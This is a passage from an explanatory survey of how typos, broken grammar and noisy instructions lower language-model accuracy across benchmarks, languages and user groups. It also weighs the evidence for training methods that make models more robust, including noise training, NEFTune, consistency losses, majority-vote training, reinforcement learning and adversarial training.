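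A separate analysis suggests that some of Opus's loss wasn't due to misunderstanding either. Romanou and colleagues compared its answers with and without step-by-step reasoning on questions with typos, missing small words and extra spaces. Without reasoning, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 89.2%, a loss of 2.8 points, compared with an average loss of 5.1 points for the same three changes in the main results. This analysis pooled questions instead of giving each benchmark equal weight, and it left out every question for which a program could not extract the model's choice. The main figures may therefore count some answers as wrong because of their format, even though a person would have understood them. With reasoning, Opus lost slightly less, 2.4 points, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 lost more when it reasoned.

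Qwen3-8B had the largest average loss over the six benchmarks, 27.3 points, when the researchers put stray quotation marks around prompts that included worked examples, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of typos. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, word-level changes lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied the errors into their code, and output such as "return numbe r" cannot run, however well the model understood the task.

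Wording accounted for about half the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. A single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Accuracy fell as typos increased in both models tested at several typo rates, and two kinds of damage together usually did more harm than one. For a developer choosing between models with similar scores on clean input, a test on the errors its own users make is probably more informative than a difference of a few points on a leaderboard.

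### Realistic typos do less harm

Brittlebench damaged about half the words, and most models lost 7 to 9 points. Zhu and colleagues damaged a tenth of the words, and their four small models lost 16 points on PIQA. The benchmarks and models differ, but the kind of typo also affects how many points models lose.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a program that imitates how people type. It replaces letters with their neighbours on the keyboard for each language, and swaps two letters only if different hands type them. It puts more errors in longer words, and places most errors towards the middle or end of a word. It leaves numbers alone, so 48 doesn't turn into 84. English speakers judged 10.0 of 15 sentences with these typos to look natural, compared with 4.8 of 15 from a simpler program that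 ignored the keyboard.

The researchers gave the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters school mathematics problems in several languages, with each kind of typo. With one typo for every ten words, it scored 53.8% on the realistic typos and 46.9% on the simpler ones. With four in ten, it scored 42.7% and 26.0%. Misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history gave scores of 53.3% and 36.2% at the same two rates. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models handle realistic typos better because their training text contains similar ones. If so, tests with random letter changes overstate how much accuracy ordinary users lose, though part of the gap could also arise because realistic typos are easier to decode.

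### Size, tuning and clean accuracy

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from three families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, in 12 languages. With one typo for every ten words, the instruction-tuned Gemma models lost 9.9%, 5.7% and 3.7% of their clean scores, in order of increasing size. The OLMo models lost 9.5%, 7.9% and 4.3%. Losses did not shrink steadily with size in the Qwen models, which lost 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7%.

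In a harsher test, larger models also kept more of their accuracy than smaller ones in every model family tested. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to stop exam candidates from pasting questions into a chatbot by inserting invisible characters after every letter. When the researchers fed in the problems one character at a time, without extra characters, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.6% to 93.0% for Qwen3-32B and from 58.9% to 24.0% for the 0.6-billion-parameter version.

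In Zhao and colleagues' tests, instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised scores on clean text but did not make models more robust. Tuned models often lost at least as many points as untuned ones. On the mathematics problems, for instance, the tuned Gemma models fell from around 48% to 33% with four typos for every ten words. Tuned models start from higher scores and so have more points to lose, which weakens the case that tuning itself makes models brittle. Adding worked examples to the prompt also raised scores without reducing the loss.

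A model's accuracy on clean text is a poor guide to how it will handle typos. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) compared 41 open models of up to 9 billion parameters on recognising what a user wants. They tested robustness on 500 requests to a voice assistant and reported results for the 28 models that scored above 30% on clean text. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the best clean accuracy, 71.8%, but typos lowered it by 11.7 points to 60.1%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 1.3 points, falling from 62.4% to 61.1%. The one-point gap between them with typos is well within chance on 500 requests.

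The largest loss that Ganesh and colleagues name is 25.9 points, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason before answering. They limited every model to 20 tokens of output, and a smaller model of the same type used all 20 on reasoning and never reached an answer. Typos might have made the larger model run out of tokens more often, in which case the limit caused part of the loss. All these results come from one random set of typos.

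Removing punctuation made almost no difference, and the loss from lowercasing was exactly 0.0 points in all 28 models. Such uniformity suggests that the requests may already have been in lower case, so that the test changed nothing. The result is therefore weak evidence that capital letters don't matter, especially as Krone and colleagues found that requests entirely in capitals could ruin an older model's performance.

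### Bad grammar

A grammatical error can leave every word correctly spelt, so it need not fragment any words, and the harm must then come from the relations between them. The closest test in Brittlebench removes small words, which lowered the eight models' scores by 4.6 to 8.3 points. Typos lowered scores more than this in seven of the models and slightly less in Claude Opus 4.5. Rewriting the questions with a different but correct sentence structure lowered the scores of Opus and the three Qwen models by at most 1.2 points, and two of the Llama models improved. So most of these models tolerate unfamiliar wording but lose accuracy when the grammar breaks down. However, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and its standard phrasing may have made some questions easier.

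Word order seems to matter less, at least for short requests. When Ganesh and colleagues swapped neighbouring words at random, the 28 models lost 2.2 points on average and 6.4 at most. A request such as "alarm set for seven" still contains the words that identify its purpose. Swaps could do more damage in a question that depends on who did what to whom, and a test of this kind would not detect that.

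Both programs produce errors unlike those of people writing in a second language. Learners do leave out articles, but they also choose wrong tenses and prepositions, often in patterns carried over from their first language. They rarely drop "of" from a sentence about quantities, where leaving it out can make the calculation ambiguous. The figures therefore show that models are sensitive to missing grammar, but don't measure the loss that a particular group of writers would see.

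Dialect differs from typos and bad grammar because it follows consistent rules of its own. A model may fail on a correct dialect sentence because its training data included too little of that dialect. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025), a paper on patients' descriptions of their symptoms, reviews earlier work and concludes that language models handle slang and typos better than older systems did but can still misunderstand rare dialect phrases. This conclusion is qualitative and doesn't show how often such misunderstandings happen or whether they change the medical advice.

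### Confused instructions to agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, calling tools such as a booking system. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how agents cope with users who give ambiguous or contradictory instructions, include too much irrelevant detail, drift off topic, or probe the limits of the agent's knowledge. They drew these categories from logs of real interactions. They also tested agents with faulty tools that returned errors or incomplete and misleading data.

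The noise in this benchmark is not typical of what users send. A language model generated it from written instructions, which the researchers repeatedly revised to lower the success of one agent, OpenAI's o3, as far as possible while keeping each task solvable. They then used the final instructions unchanged for all 24 models. This is an adversarial search against o3, followed by a test of whether the resulting noise harms other models.

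On τ²-bench, which simulates conversations between an agent and a user, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 completed 81% of tasks without noise, 72% with noisy users and 61% with noisy tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning completed 73%, 65% and 57%. With noisy users, o3 fell only from 70% to 68%, although the noise was designed to harm it. The search for harmful noise may therefore not have come close to the worst possible user, and the other models' losses are not a worst case either.

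Across all models and tests, success fell by 20.8% on average. Judging by the individual scores, this is a relative drop. It includes the effects of both noisy users and noisy tools, and noisy tools did more harm. Among the types of user noise, contradictory instructions did the most damage, while ambiguous ones had a limited effect. Wang and colleagues think agents can often guess what an ambiguous user probably meant. These guesses succeed partly because the benchmark keeps every task solvable, and real users' requests don't always meet that condition.

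In most scenarios, agents with reasoning on were somewhat less robust than agents without it. The models with reasoning on often treated irrelevant details as important and built elaborate justifications around them.

### Consistency in the newest models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, all released in late July 2026 or later, on 136 groups of four easy questions. The questions in each group differ in names, clause order or visual layout. They require the same skill, but the right answer may change. More than half the groups include images. The benchmark did not use typos or bad grammar.

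The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter score, which counts a group as correct only if the model would answer all four versions correctly in four tries each, or 16 answers in all. If a model that is right 97% of the time made its errors at random, it would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The higher actual score means that the models tend to get certain questions wrong repeatedly and answer most others reliably. Weaker models were far less consistent, and the lowest score among the 12 models that Kelly and colleagues highlight was 18.6%.

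These numbers overstate how often the models fail on easy questions in general, since the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so text alone causes fewer problems. People were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions, which is below the best models' accuracy on a single try. The newest models therefore probably handle small changes to a clean text question well. These results can't be used to estimate the loss from misspelling. Brittlebench measures that loss, but its figures are for models at least a year old.

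### Who bears the loss

The drop in score varies widely by language. Zhao and colleagues report the following relative drops, in per cent, with one typo for every ten words. A negative number means the score rose.

| | English | German | French | Greek | Arabic | Russian | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | −2.0 | 1.5 | 2.8 | −0.2 | 9.7 | 11.9 | 9.4 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 10.0 | 17.5 |
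| OLMo 2 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 15.8 | 8.6 | 5.9 |

Typos lower scores more in Hindi than in English in every model family, and with Qwen, Bengali scores fall the most. Scores on clean text were already lower in these languages, so typos add to an existing disadvantage. OLMo's small drop in Bengali isn't evidence of robustness, because its score on clean text is only 20.3% and has little room to fall. The amount of training text can't fully explain the losses, since Russian is well represented online and still fared badly in two of the three families.

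People who use cheaper services are also more exposed, because these often run on small models. So are people who can't tell when an answer is wrong. A lawyer who types carelessly can spot a bad answer, but a tenant facing eviction may act on it. Lou and Shin (2026) make this case in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* for people who go to court without a lawyer. About three-quarters of the twenty million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one such person. Judges and court clerks describe their filings as hard to read, with important facts missing or buried in a long story. Legal benchmarks, by contrast, use questions that experts have already put in order.

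Lou and Shin put typos into 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams and gave them to three small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini. Accuracy generally fell, and the models' ranking changed. Several of GPT-4.1-nano's answers began by pointing out a likely typo. The questions had one typo for every two, three or four words, far more than most real messages, and Lou and Shin draw no firm conclusions because the sample was so small.

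They also warn that progress on clean benchmarks could widen the gap between people with lawyers and people without, if models improve mainly on well-prepared questions. The evidence on typos is mixed. In two of Zhao and colleagues' three model families, larger models lost a smaller share of their accuracy, which would narrow the gap. But in Ganesh and colleagues' comparison, the model with the best clean accuracy lost nine times as many points as a closely related model.

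## Noise training: learning from misspelt and garbled text

The most direct response to the performance losses that typos and bad grammar cause is to train a model on text that contains them. In noise training, a developer fine-tunes the model on altered prompts, each paired with the correct answer to the original prompt. The web text that models first learn from already contains many misspellings, but *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (Alajrami, Tan and Aletras, 2025) points out that the examples used to turn them into assistants are much tidier. Developers often use another model to generate or reword these examples, and such models write clean prose.

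### The procedure

1. The developer chooses the kinds of error and two rates: the share of prompts to alter, and the share of words to alter in each.
2. A program makes the errors, or the developer collects prompts in which people made them.
3. Each altered prompt keeps its original answer. The developer should drop any prompt for which that answer is no longer right.
4. The developer mixes altered prompts with clean ones, so that the model keeps practising on ordinary text.
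5. The developer fine-tunes the model on the mixture with the usual loss.
6. The developer tests the model on new prompts, both clean and altered, and compares it with a model that had the same fine-tuning without the errors.

Any fine-tuning can change a model's scores, so without the comparison in the last step, the developer can't tell how much of the change came from the errors in the training text.

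Alajrami and colleagues used six alterations. The table shows each applied to one instruction from their data. The two deletion rows are made-up examples that follow their rules, and the other alterations are theirs.

| Alteration | Instruction |
|---|---|
| None | Rewrite the given paragraph in a shorter, easier to understand form. |
| Small words deleted | Rewrite given paragraph shorter, easier understand form. |
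| A quarter of the words shuffled | Rewrite shorter given paragraph in a easier, the to understand form. |
| A quarter deleted | Rewrite the paragraph in easier to understand form. |
| A quarter replaced | Rewrite the previous paragraph in a new, easier to understand it. |
| Extra words inserted | Rewrite the given paragraph in a shorter form, easier than to understand form better. |
| A quarter misspelt | Rewrite the givdn paragraphu in a shorter, easier to understand frm. |

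The misspelt version is still a request for a shorter paragraph. The versions with deleted and replaced words no longer contain "shorter", but the stored answer is still a short paragraph. A model trained on pairs like these learns to shorten text without being asked.

A developer can alter each prompt once and reuse the result, or alter it again on each pass through the data. The flight request discussed earlier has 875 one-letter variants. Reusing a single alteration trains the model on only one of them, however long training lasts, while ten passes with fresh noise train it on up to ten. Fresh noise therefore comes closer to minimising the average loss over possible changes, which is the aim of noise training, and it makes a particular misspelling harder to memorise. The choice makes no difference when training takes a single pass, as in the experiments of Alajrami and colleagues.

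### A test with four models

Alajrami and colleagues combined three public sets of instructions into 122,806 examples and made five mixtures, in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions were altered. They divided the altered instructions evenly among the six alterations. They did not alter any text that accompanied an instruction, such as a paragraph to be rewritten. They fine-tuned four models that had no previous instruction tuning: Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion.

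For testing, they altered benchmark questions in the same six ways. The table compares models tuned on the all-clean and all-altered mixtures. BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, which the models worked through step by step. Scores are in per cent, and each drop is the score on the clean test minus the score when every question was altered.

| | Tuned on clean: clean test | Altered test | Drop | Tuned on altered: clean test | Altered test | Drop |
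|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Qwen-7B | 74.3 | 68.9 | 5.4 | 74.3 | 69.2 | 5.1 |
| MMLU, Llama-8B | 65.8 | 60.7 | 5.1 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 4.8 |
| MMLU, Qwen-72B | 85.8 | 80.5 | 5.3 | 85.8 | 80.6 | 5.2 |
| MMLU, Llama-70B | 78.1 | 71.4 | 6.7 | 78.6 | 72.8 | 5.8 |
| BBH, Qwen-7B | 66.8 | 50.6 | 16.2 | 66.6 | 53.8 | 12.8 |
| BBH, Llama-8B | 63.0 | 56.5 | 6.5 | 66.2 | 56.8 | 9.4 |
| BBH, Qwen-72B | 83.8 | 70.8 | 13.0 | 83.6 | 70.8 | 12.8 |
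| BBH, Llama-70B | 81.8 | 70.1 | 11.7 | 81.7 | 70.8 | 10.9 |

Llama-70B gained the most from noise training on MMLU. Its score rose by 1.4 points on altered questions and 0.5 points on clean ones, so the drop from clean to altered questions shrank by only 0.9 points, from 6.7 to 5.8, or about an eighth. In the other three models, the drop shrank by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

The direction of the effect is consistent, since the drop again shrank in all four models, by 0.3 to 0.6 points, when the researchers left the worked examples out of the MMLU prompts. The size of the effect is less certain. Clean MMLU scores were identical across the three runs of each test, which suggests that each model was trained only once and that the runs differed in how the program altered the questions. If so, repeating the training could shift the scores by as much as the gain.

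The largest improvement, on BBH with Qwen-7B, came from avoiding most of the damage that ordinary tuning does, and noise training added no robustness that the model didn't already have. Before any fine-tuning, the model scored 54.9% on the altered questions. Tuning on clean instructions lowered the score by 4.3 points, and tuning on altered ones lowered it by 1.1. These results fit the suggestion by Zhao and colleagues that instruction tuning may make models more vulnerable to noise. When Qwen-7B had to answer directly, without step-by-step reasoning, tuning on altered instructions left it slightly worse on altered questions (42.1% against 43.2%).

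The gap between Llama-8B's clean and altered scores on BBH grew only because the clean score rose by 3.2 points while the altered score barely moved, so the wider gap would not leave that model's users worse off.

In Alajrami and colleagues' results, Llama-70B benefits modestly and Qwen-72B hardly at all, although they write that the larger models benefit substantially. The test was also favourable, because training and testing used the same six alterations. It can't show how much the training helped with typos, because only a sixth of the altered questions were misspelt and the scores combine all six kinds of alteration. A real gain on misspelt questions could be hidden in scores that also include questions no training would make answerable.

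### Questions that no longer have an answer

The results on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, suggest that many altered questions were of that kind. Qwen-7B scored about 80% on clean problems. On fully altered ones it scored between 44.2% and 45.1%, whichever of the five mixtures it had trained on. Qwen-72B fell from about 90% to between 55% and 56%.

A likely reason is that deleting or replacing words removes facts that the problem needs. Suppose a problem depends on three numbers, and the program deletes a quarter of the words, treating numbers like any other word. All three numbers would remain about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75), so 58% of these problems would lose at least one. Deletion and replacement produced a third of the altered problems, so missing numbers alone would make about 19% of all altered problems unanswerable. A model that solves 80% of clean problems would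 lose about 15 points this way, which would explain just under half of the 35 points that Qwen-7B lost. Shuffling could account for more by attaching numbers to the wrong things. This explanation is an inference, which could be tested by scoring each type of alteration separately or by asking people to solve the altered problems.

Some answers from Llama-70B are consistent with this. After training on fully altered instructions, the model was asked which of two sentences had the correct adjective order. It answered correctly when the question was misspelt and when it lacked small words. It answered wrongly when the program had replaced "correct" with "following" and when the program had deleted "sentence" and "order". A person would also have had trouble with the two versions the model got wrong, though these are only four examples.

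Alajrami and colleagues trained Llama-8B on instructions with shuffled words, then tested it on clean benchmarks. When every word was shuffled, the model scored 58.0% on GSM8K and 62.3% on BBH, compared with 56.0% and 60.9% after training on readable instructions. These differences are no larger than the variation between runs, so the model apparently learned as much from the scrambled instructions as from the readable ones. The text and answer that accompany each instruction may be enough to reveal the task, in which case a model can complete noise training without learning to read the noise. The researchers suggest that the altered wording acts as regularisation, keeping the model from relying too heavily on the exact phrasing of its training data.

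Tao and colleagues tried a narrower form of the method, corrupting only individual characters in a fraction of the prompts during instruction tuning. Accuracy on noisy prompts improved, and accuracy on clean prompts stayed within a point of the ordinary model's. They also tried adding noise later, by fine-tuning the last four layers of a finished model on pairs of clean and noisy text. By their measure, the model appeared to become more stable under noise, but its accuracy on actual tasks fell to nearly zero. They conclude that developers should introduce noise during instruction tuning and not afterwards. One failed attempt is weak evidence for such a general rule, but it does show why measuring stability is not enough, because a model may respond steadily to noise even when it can no longer do its tasks.

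### Random noise in the embeddings

Noise can also go into the numbers that represent the text. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, left the prompts as they were and added small random numbers to their embeddings during fine-tuning:

$$X' = X + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}\,\varepsilon$$

*X* holds the embeddings of a training example with *L* tokens, each represented by *d* numbers. The program draws every entry of ε (epsilon) at random between −1 and 1, and does so again at every training step. The developer chooses α (alpha), which sets the strength of the noise. Jain, Chiang and colleagues tried values of 5, 10 and 15.

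The square root keeps the total amount of noise the same for short and long examples. The square of a random number between −1 and 1 averages 1/3, so ε, which has *L* × *d* entries, has a length of about √(*Ld*/3). Multiplying by α/√(*Ld*) reduces that length to about α/√3, or 2.9 when α is 5. This scaling comes from adversarial training, but the method doesn't search for harmful noise. At test time, the model receives embeddings without added noise.

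The results were striking when they appeared. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on an instruction set called Alpaca, and GPT-4 compared its answers to 805 prompts with those of an older OpenAI model. Adding noise during fine-tuning raised the share of LLaMA's answers that GPT-4 preferred from 29.8% to 64.7%. The average over four training sets rose from 57.7% to 72.8%. Scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, stayed about the same. With a memory-saving fine-tuning method and ChatGPT as the judge, the best gain on Alpaca was under 5 points for the same model and about 10 for the 13-billion-parameter version.

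The model trained with noise fitted its training examples less closely but did slightly better on a different set of instructions. Its answers copied less of the wording in the training data. They were also longer, and people and automatic judges tend to prefer longer answers. Jain, Chiang and colleagues argue that length alone can't explain the gain.

None of these scores measures how well a model copes with typos, and the noise may not prepare it for them. NEFTune moves every embedding slightly in a random direction, whereas a typo replaces one or two embeddings with those of entirely different tokens, as when "young" became "you" and "neg", and leaves the rest unchanged. The method is evidence that random noise can make fine-tuning generalise better, but not that it helps models read misspelt words.

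### Rewarding the same answer to both versions

Ordinary noise training treats the clean prompt and its altered copy as unrelated examples. Consistency training links them with an extra term in the loss that grows as the model's answers to the two versions diverge. One such method is Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning, or PPCL, which Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared with simpler training. With equal weight on the two versions, its loss is

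$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\log p_\theta(y\mid x')+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big)$$

Here *x* is the clean prompt, *x*′ the altered one and *y* the correct answer. The first two terms are the ordinary losses on the two versions. The third is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and λ (lambda) sets its weight. For two sets of probabilities *p* and *q*, with *m* as their average,

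$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{m(a)}+\tfrac12\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{m(a)}$$

where the sums run over the possible outputs *a*.

Suppose a booking assistant gives "flight" a probability of 90% and "hotel" 10% on the clean request, but 50% each on the misspelt one. The average is 70% and 30%, and the divergence comes to about 0.10. The ordinary losses are 0.11 and 0.69, so with λ set to 1 the total is about 0.90. The divergence would be zero if the model gave the same probabilities for both requests, even if it gave "hotel" 90% each time, so only the ordinary losses steer it towards the right answer, "flight".

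Some methods omit those two terms. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines consistency training broadly as any procedure that makes a model's outputs or internal states more alike across related inputs without using correct answers. This lets a developer train on real prompts that nobody has labelled, but the model may learn to make the same mistake across related inputs.

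*Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) combines a task loss with a consistency loss. In the formula, the consistency loss holds the model's answer to the altered prompt fixed and pulls its answer to the clean prompt towards that fixed answer. For typos, a developer would normally want to hold the answer to the clean prompt fixed and adjust the other.

Long answers pose a further difficulty because, as *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) points out, two responses can be similar overall and still differ on a crucial name, relation or conclusion. A confirmation for a flight to Newark and one for a flight to New York might share nearly every word, and a loss averaged over the whole answer would barely reflect the difference.

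### Learning from a majority vote

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on its own majority answer instead of a label. The model answers each question in several wordings, between 4 and 15 depending on the dataset. If more than half of the answers agree, training pushes the model to give that answer for every wording. It also pulls the model's less confident and dissenting answers towards its most confident majority answers. If no answer has a majority, as when ten wordings split five to five, the program skips the question.

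The researchers tested the method on 11 classification datasets with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Agreement, the chance that two randomly chosen wordings get the same answer, rose from 66.9% to 78.5% on average. The mean F1 score rose from 47.5 to 56.5, and its variation between wordings fell by about a third. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct showed similar gains, with agreement up 14.2 points and F1 up 8.0. When the researchers trained Qwen on one dataset and tested it on another, F1 rose in 74 of 80 combinations.

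Most of the benefit came from training on the majority answer. This alone, without aligning the wordings any further, raised agreement by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4, compared with 11.6 and 8.9 for the full method. The method depends on the model being right more often than not. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the untrained model had an F1 of only 11.5. Training lowered it to 10.0 while raising agreement from 85.0% to 87.0%, so the model became more consistent but less accurate.

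Hejabi and colleagues varied the wording of the prompts but did not test typos. They compared their method with the untrained model and with another method that needs no labels, so their results don't show whether their method would beat ordinary training on varied prompts with known answers.

Sadrieh and Štefánik did make such a comparison for PPCL. They trained four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with new kinds of task. Here too the prompts differed in wording and structure, not spelling. PPCL rarely did better than ordinary training on varied wordings. On held-out examples from the training tasks, it made both Llama models' answers more consistent than any other method did, but that advantage disappeared on new tasks. Whatever the method, the gap between a model's best and worst wording remained at 40% to 57% of its performance.

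How the developer grouped the examples made more difference. Training programs adjust a model after each small group of examples, called a batch. Putting every wording of a question in the same batch worked less well than using one wording per batch. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that the wordings pulled 57% to 64% of the parameters in conflicting directions, so their effects partly cancelled out. It is an open question whether clean and misspelt copies of a prompt conflict as much, but a developer can test both arrangements at no extra cost.

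### Rewarding results instead of copying answers

The methods so far, except those without labels, use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce a stored answer. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Because the model trains on its own reasoning, it may forget less of what it learned earlier.

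In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) compared the two on distractors, which are irrelevant or misleading passages placed alongside a question. They built a training set of questions with distractors, some random and some written to look relevant. One version of reinforcement learning rewarded only the final answer, while another also rewarded the model for picking out the useful information. The table shows average scores over 11 benchmarks in the hardest setting, where the distractors looked relevant.

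| | No training | Supervised | Reward for answer | Reward for answer and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The researchers tested each model with three kinds of distractor. Supervised tuning lowered the average score in eight of the nine combinations of model and distractor, while rewarding the final answer raised it in eight. Adding a reward for evidence raised the average above what rewarding the final answer alone achieved in all nine.

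The averages are harmonic means, which weight low scores heavily. DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.8 on one test of tool use before training and 6.3 after training with a reward for the answer. That change alone would lift its average from 6.3 to about 17, which is more than half of the reported rise. For the 30-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning added at most 2.8 points in this setting.

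Lee and colleagues blame the failure of supervised tuning on catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities. Their comparison doesn't include a model tuned on the same questions without distractors, so it doesn't separate the effect of the noise from that of the tuning. Distractors also differ from typos because they add misleading text but leave the question intact.

*Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on misspelt prompts without needing clean prompts or correct programs. The model first tries to clean up a prompt, and the method discards the attempt if it changes the prompt's length by more than half. The model then writes 64 programs from the cleaned prompt. The method groups programs that have the same structure and takes one from the largest group as the target. Finally, the model writes 32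 programs from the uncleaned prompt and earns a higher reward the more closely they resemble the target.

The prompts contained character errors, changed words or paraphrased passages. The share of problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over three benchmarks and all three kinds of change, rose by 4.0 percentage points for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, 3.5 for one with 6.7 billion and 3.0 for one with 32 billion. With character errors alone, the average gain was 3.7 points. On HumanEval prompts with character errors, the smallest model's score rose from 53.0% to 55.5%, or four more of the 164 problems. Without the clean-up step, its score fell to 51.2%.

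Training used the same prompts as the later test, though without the answers, so some of the gain may come from getting better at those problems rather than at reading text with errors. The method also takes a lot of computation, with about a hundred programs per prompt at each of 100 training steps. Yang, Nguyen and colleagues suggest running it in the background on prompts that users have already sent.

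### When an alteration makes the answer wrong

Every method that alters a question but keeps its stored answer assumes that the answer is still correct. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) say in *DenoiseRL* that this is unsafe for mathematics, because changing a problem statement usually invalidates its answer. They leave the problem unchanged and begin the model's solution with the opening of a weaker model's wrong solution, from which the model must recover. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised average scores on five reasoning benchmarks by 2.6 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. Their objection holds when a program deletes a number or changes 48 to 84, but it is too strong for most spelling errors, which leave a problem readable.

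*Adaptive Distraction* (2025) tested whether adding distracting material to a question changes its answer. Five students compared 800 questions that a model had altered in this way with the originals. They judged that the original answer still held for 99% of questions from one dataset and 91% from another. At those rates, between 1% and 9% of the altered examples in a training set would teach the wrong answer.

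A developer can screen for such cases. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark of altered tasks, keeps an altered item only if two other models can still find the correct answer without being shown it. GPT-5 then compares the original with the edited text and rejects any change to facts, quantities, conditions or intent, but allows spelling errors that a reader can undo. People make the final decision on every altered text. The same screening would suit training data, but it would also remove readable prompts that the two models happen to misread, and a new model has the most to learn from these. It would take less work to stop the program that adds errors from changing numbers, names and dates.

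Later training can repair some of the damage from bad examples. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports on models that were first trained on corrupted solutions to mathematics problems. In one group, the corruption lowered accuracy by up to 16.5 points before reinforcement learning and by at most 1.1 afterwards. But the reward must be based on correct answers. If a prompt is missing a number needed to solve the problem, reinforcement learning that still uses the original answer will reward the same guess that supervised tuning would have taught.

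### Clean accuracy and small models

Noise training reduces accuracy on clean text only slightly when developers add it to ordinary instruction tuning. Alajrami and colleagues found that training on fully altered instructions changed clean scores on MMLU and GSM8K by less than a point in every model. The serious losses in clean accuracy came from other choices, such as fine-tuning a few layers of a finished model or using supervised tuning on questions with distractors.

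The evidence on small models is mixed. Alajrami and colleagues found that their two smaller models gained less consistently. On fully altered GSM8K problems, Llama-8B scored 30.5% before fine-tuning, 28.1% after tuning on clean instructions and 27.8% after tuning on altered ones. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that the smallest models gained the most from varied wordings. When given the wording it handled worst, Llama3.2-1B improved from 0.210 to 0.363 on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the reference answer. Several of the same methods lowered that score for Llama3.1-8B.

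One possible explanation is that a reworded prompt still contains everything the model needs, while a prompt missing a quarter of its words may not. A small model has much to gain from practice on reworded prompts but is less able to guess what missing words meant. If so, a developer with a small model would probably do better to train it on errors a reader can correct, at about the rate real users make them, than on the heavy deletions and replacements that made up a third of the altered data in the largest test.

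## Adversarial training: searching for the input that does most damage

Noise training picks errors at random, so many of the training examples may contain typos that the model already handles correctly. In adversarial training, the developer instead searches for the error that most harms the current model's performance and trains the model on it.

The method comes from image recognition, where a program can search by brightening a pixel very slightly and checking whether the loss rises. Text doesn't allow changes that small, since a program can turn "hotel" into "hovel" but can't move the word a thousandth of the way there. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, therefore shifted the text's embeddings, which are numbers, instead of changing the text itself. The alternative is to list real edits and use the gradient to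 predict which would do most harm. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, tried both approaches.

### Shifting the embeddings

Each training step runs as follows.

1. Look up the embeddings *e* of the clean text and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient *g* of the loss with respect to *e*.
3. Add a small amount ε to every number in *e* whose gradient is positive, and subtract ε from every number whose gradient is negative.
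4. Compute the loss on the shifted embeddings, using the original answer, and adjust the model's parameters to lower it.

In symbols, the shift and its predicted effect are

$$\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g),\qquad \ell(e+\delta)\approx \ell(e)+\sum_k g_k\,\delta_k$$

The sum is largest when every δ has the same sign as its gradient. Suppose *e* had only three numbers, with gradients of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, and ε were 0.01. The shifts would be 0.01, −0.01 and 0.01, and the predicted rise in loss would be 0.01 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.008. Random shifts would raise some terms and lower others, so the predicted change in loss would average zero.

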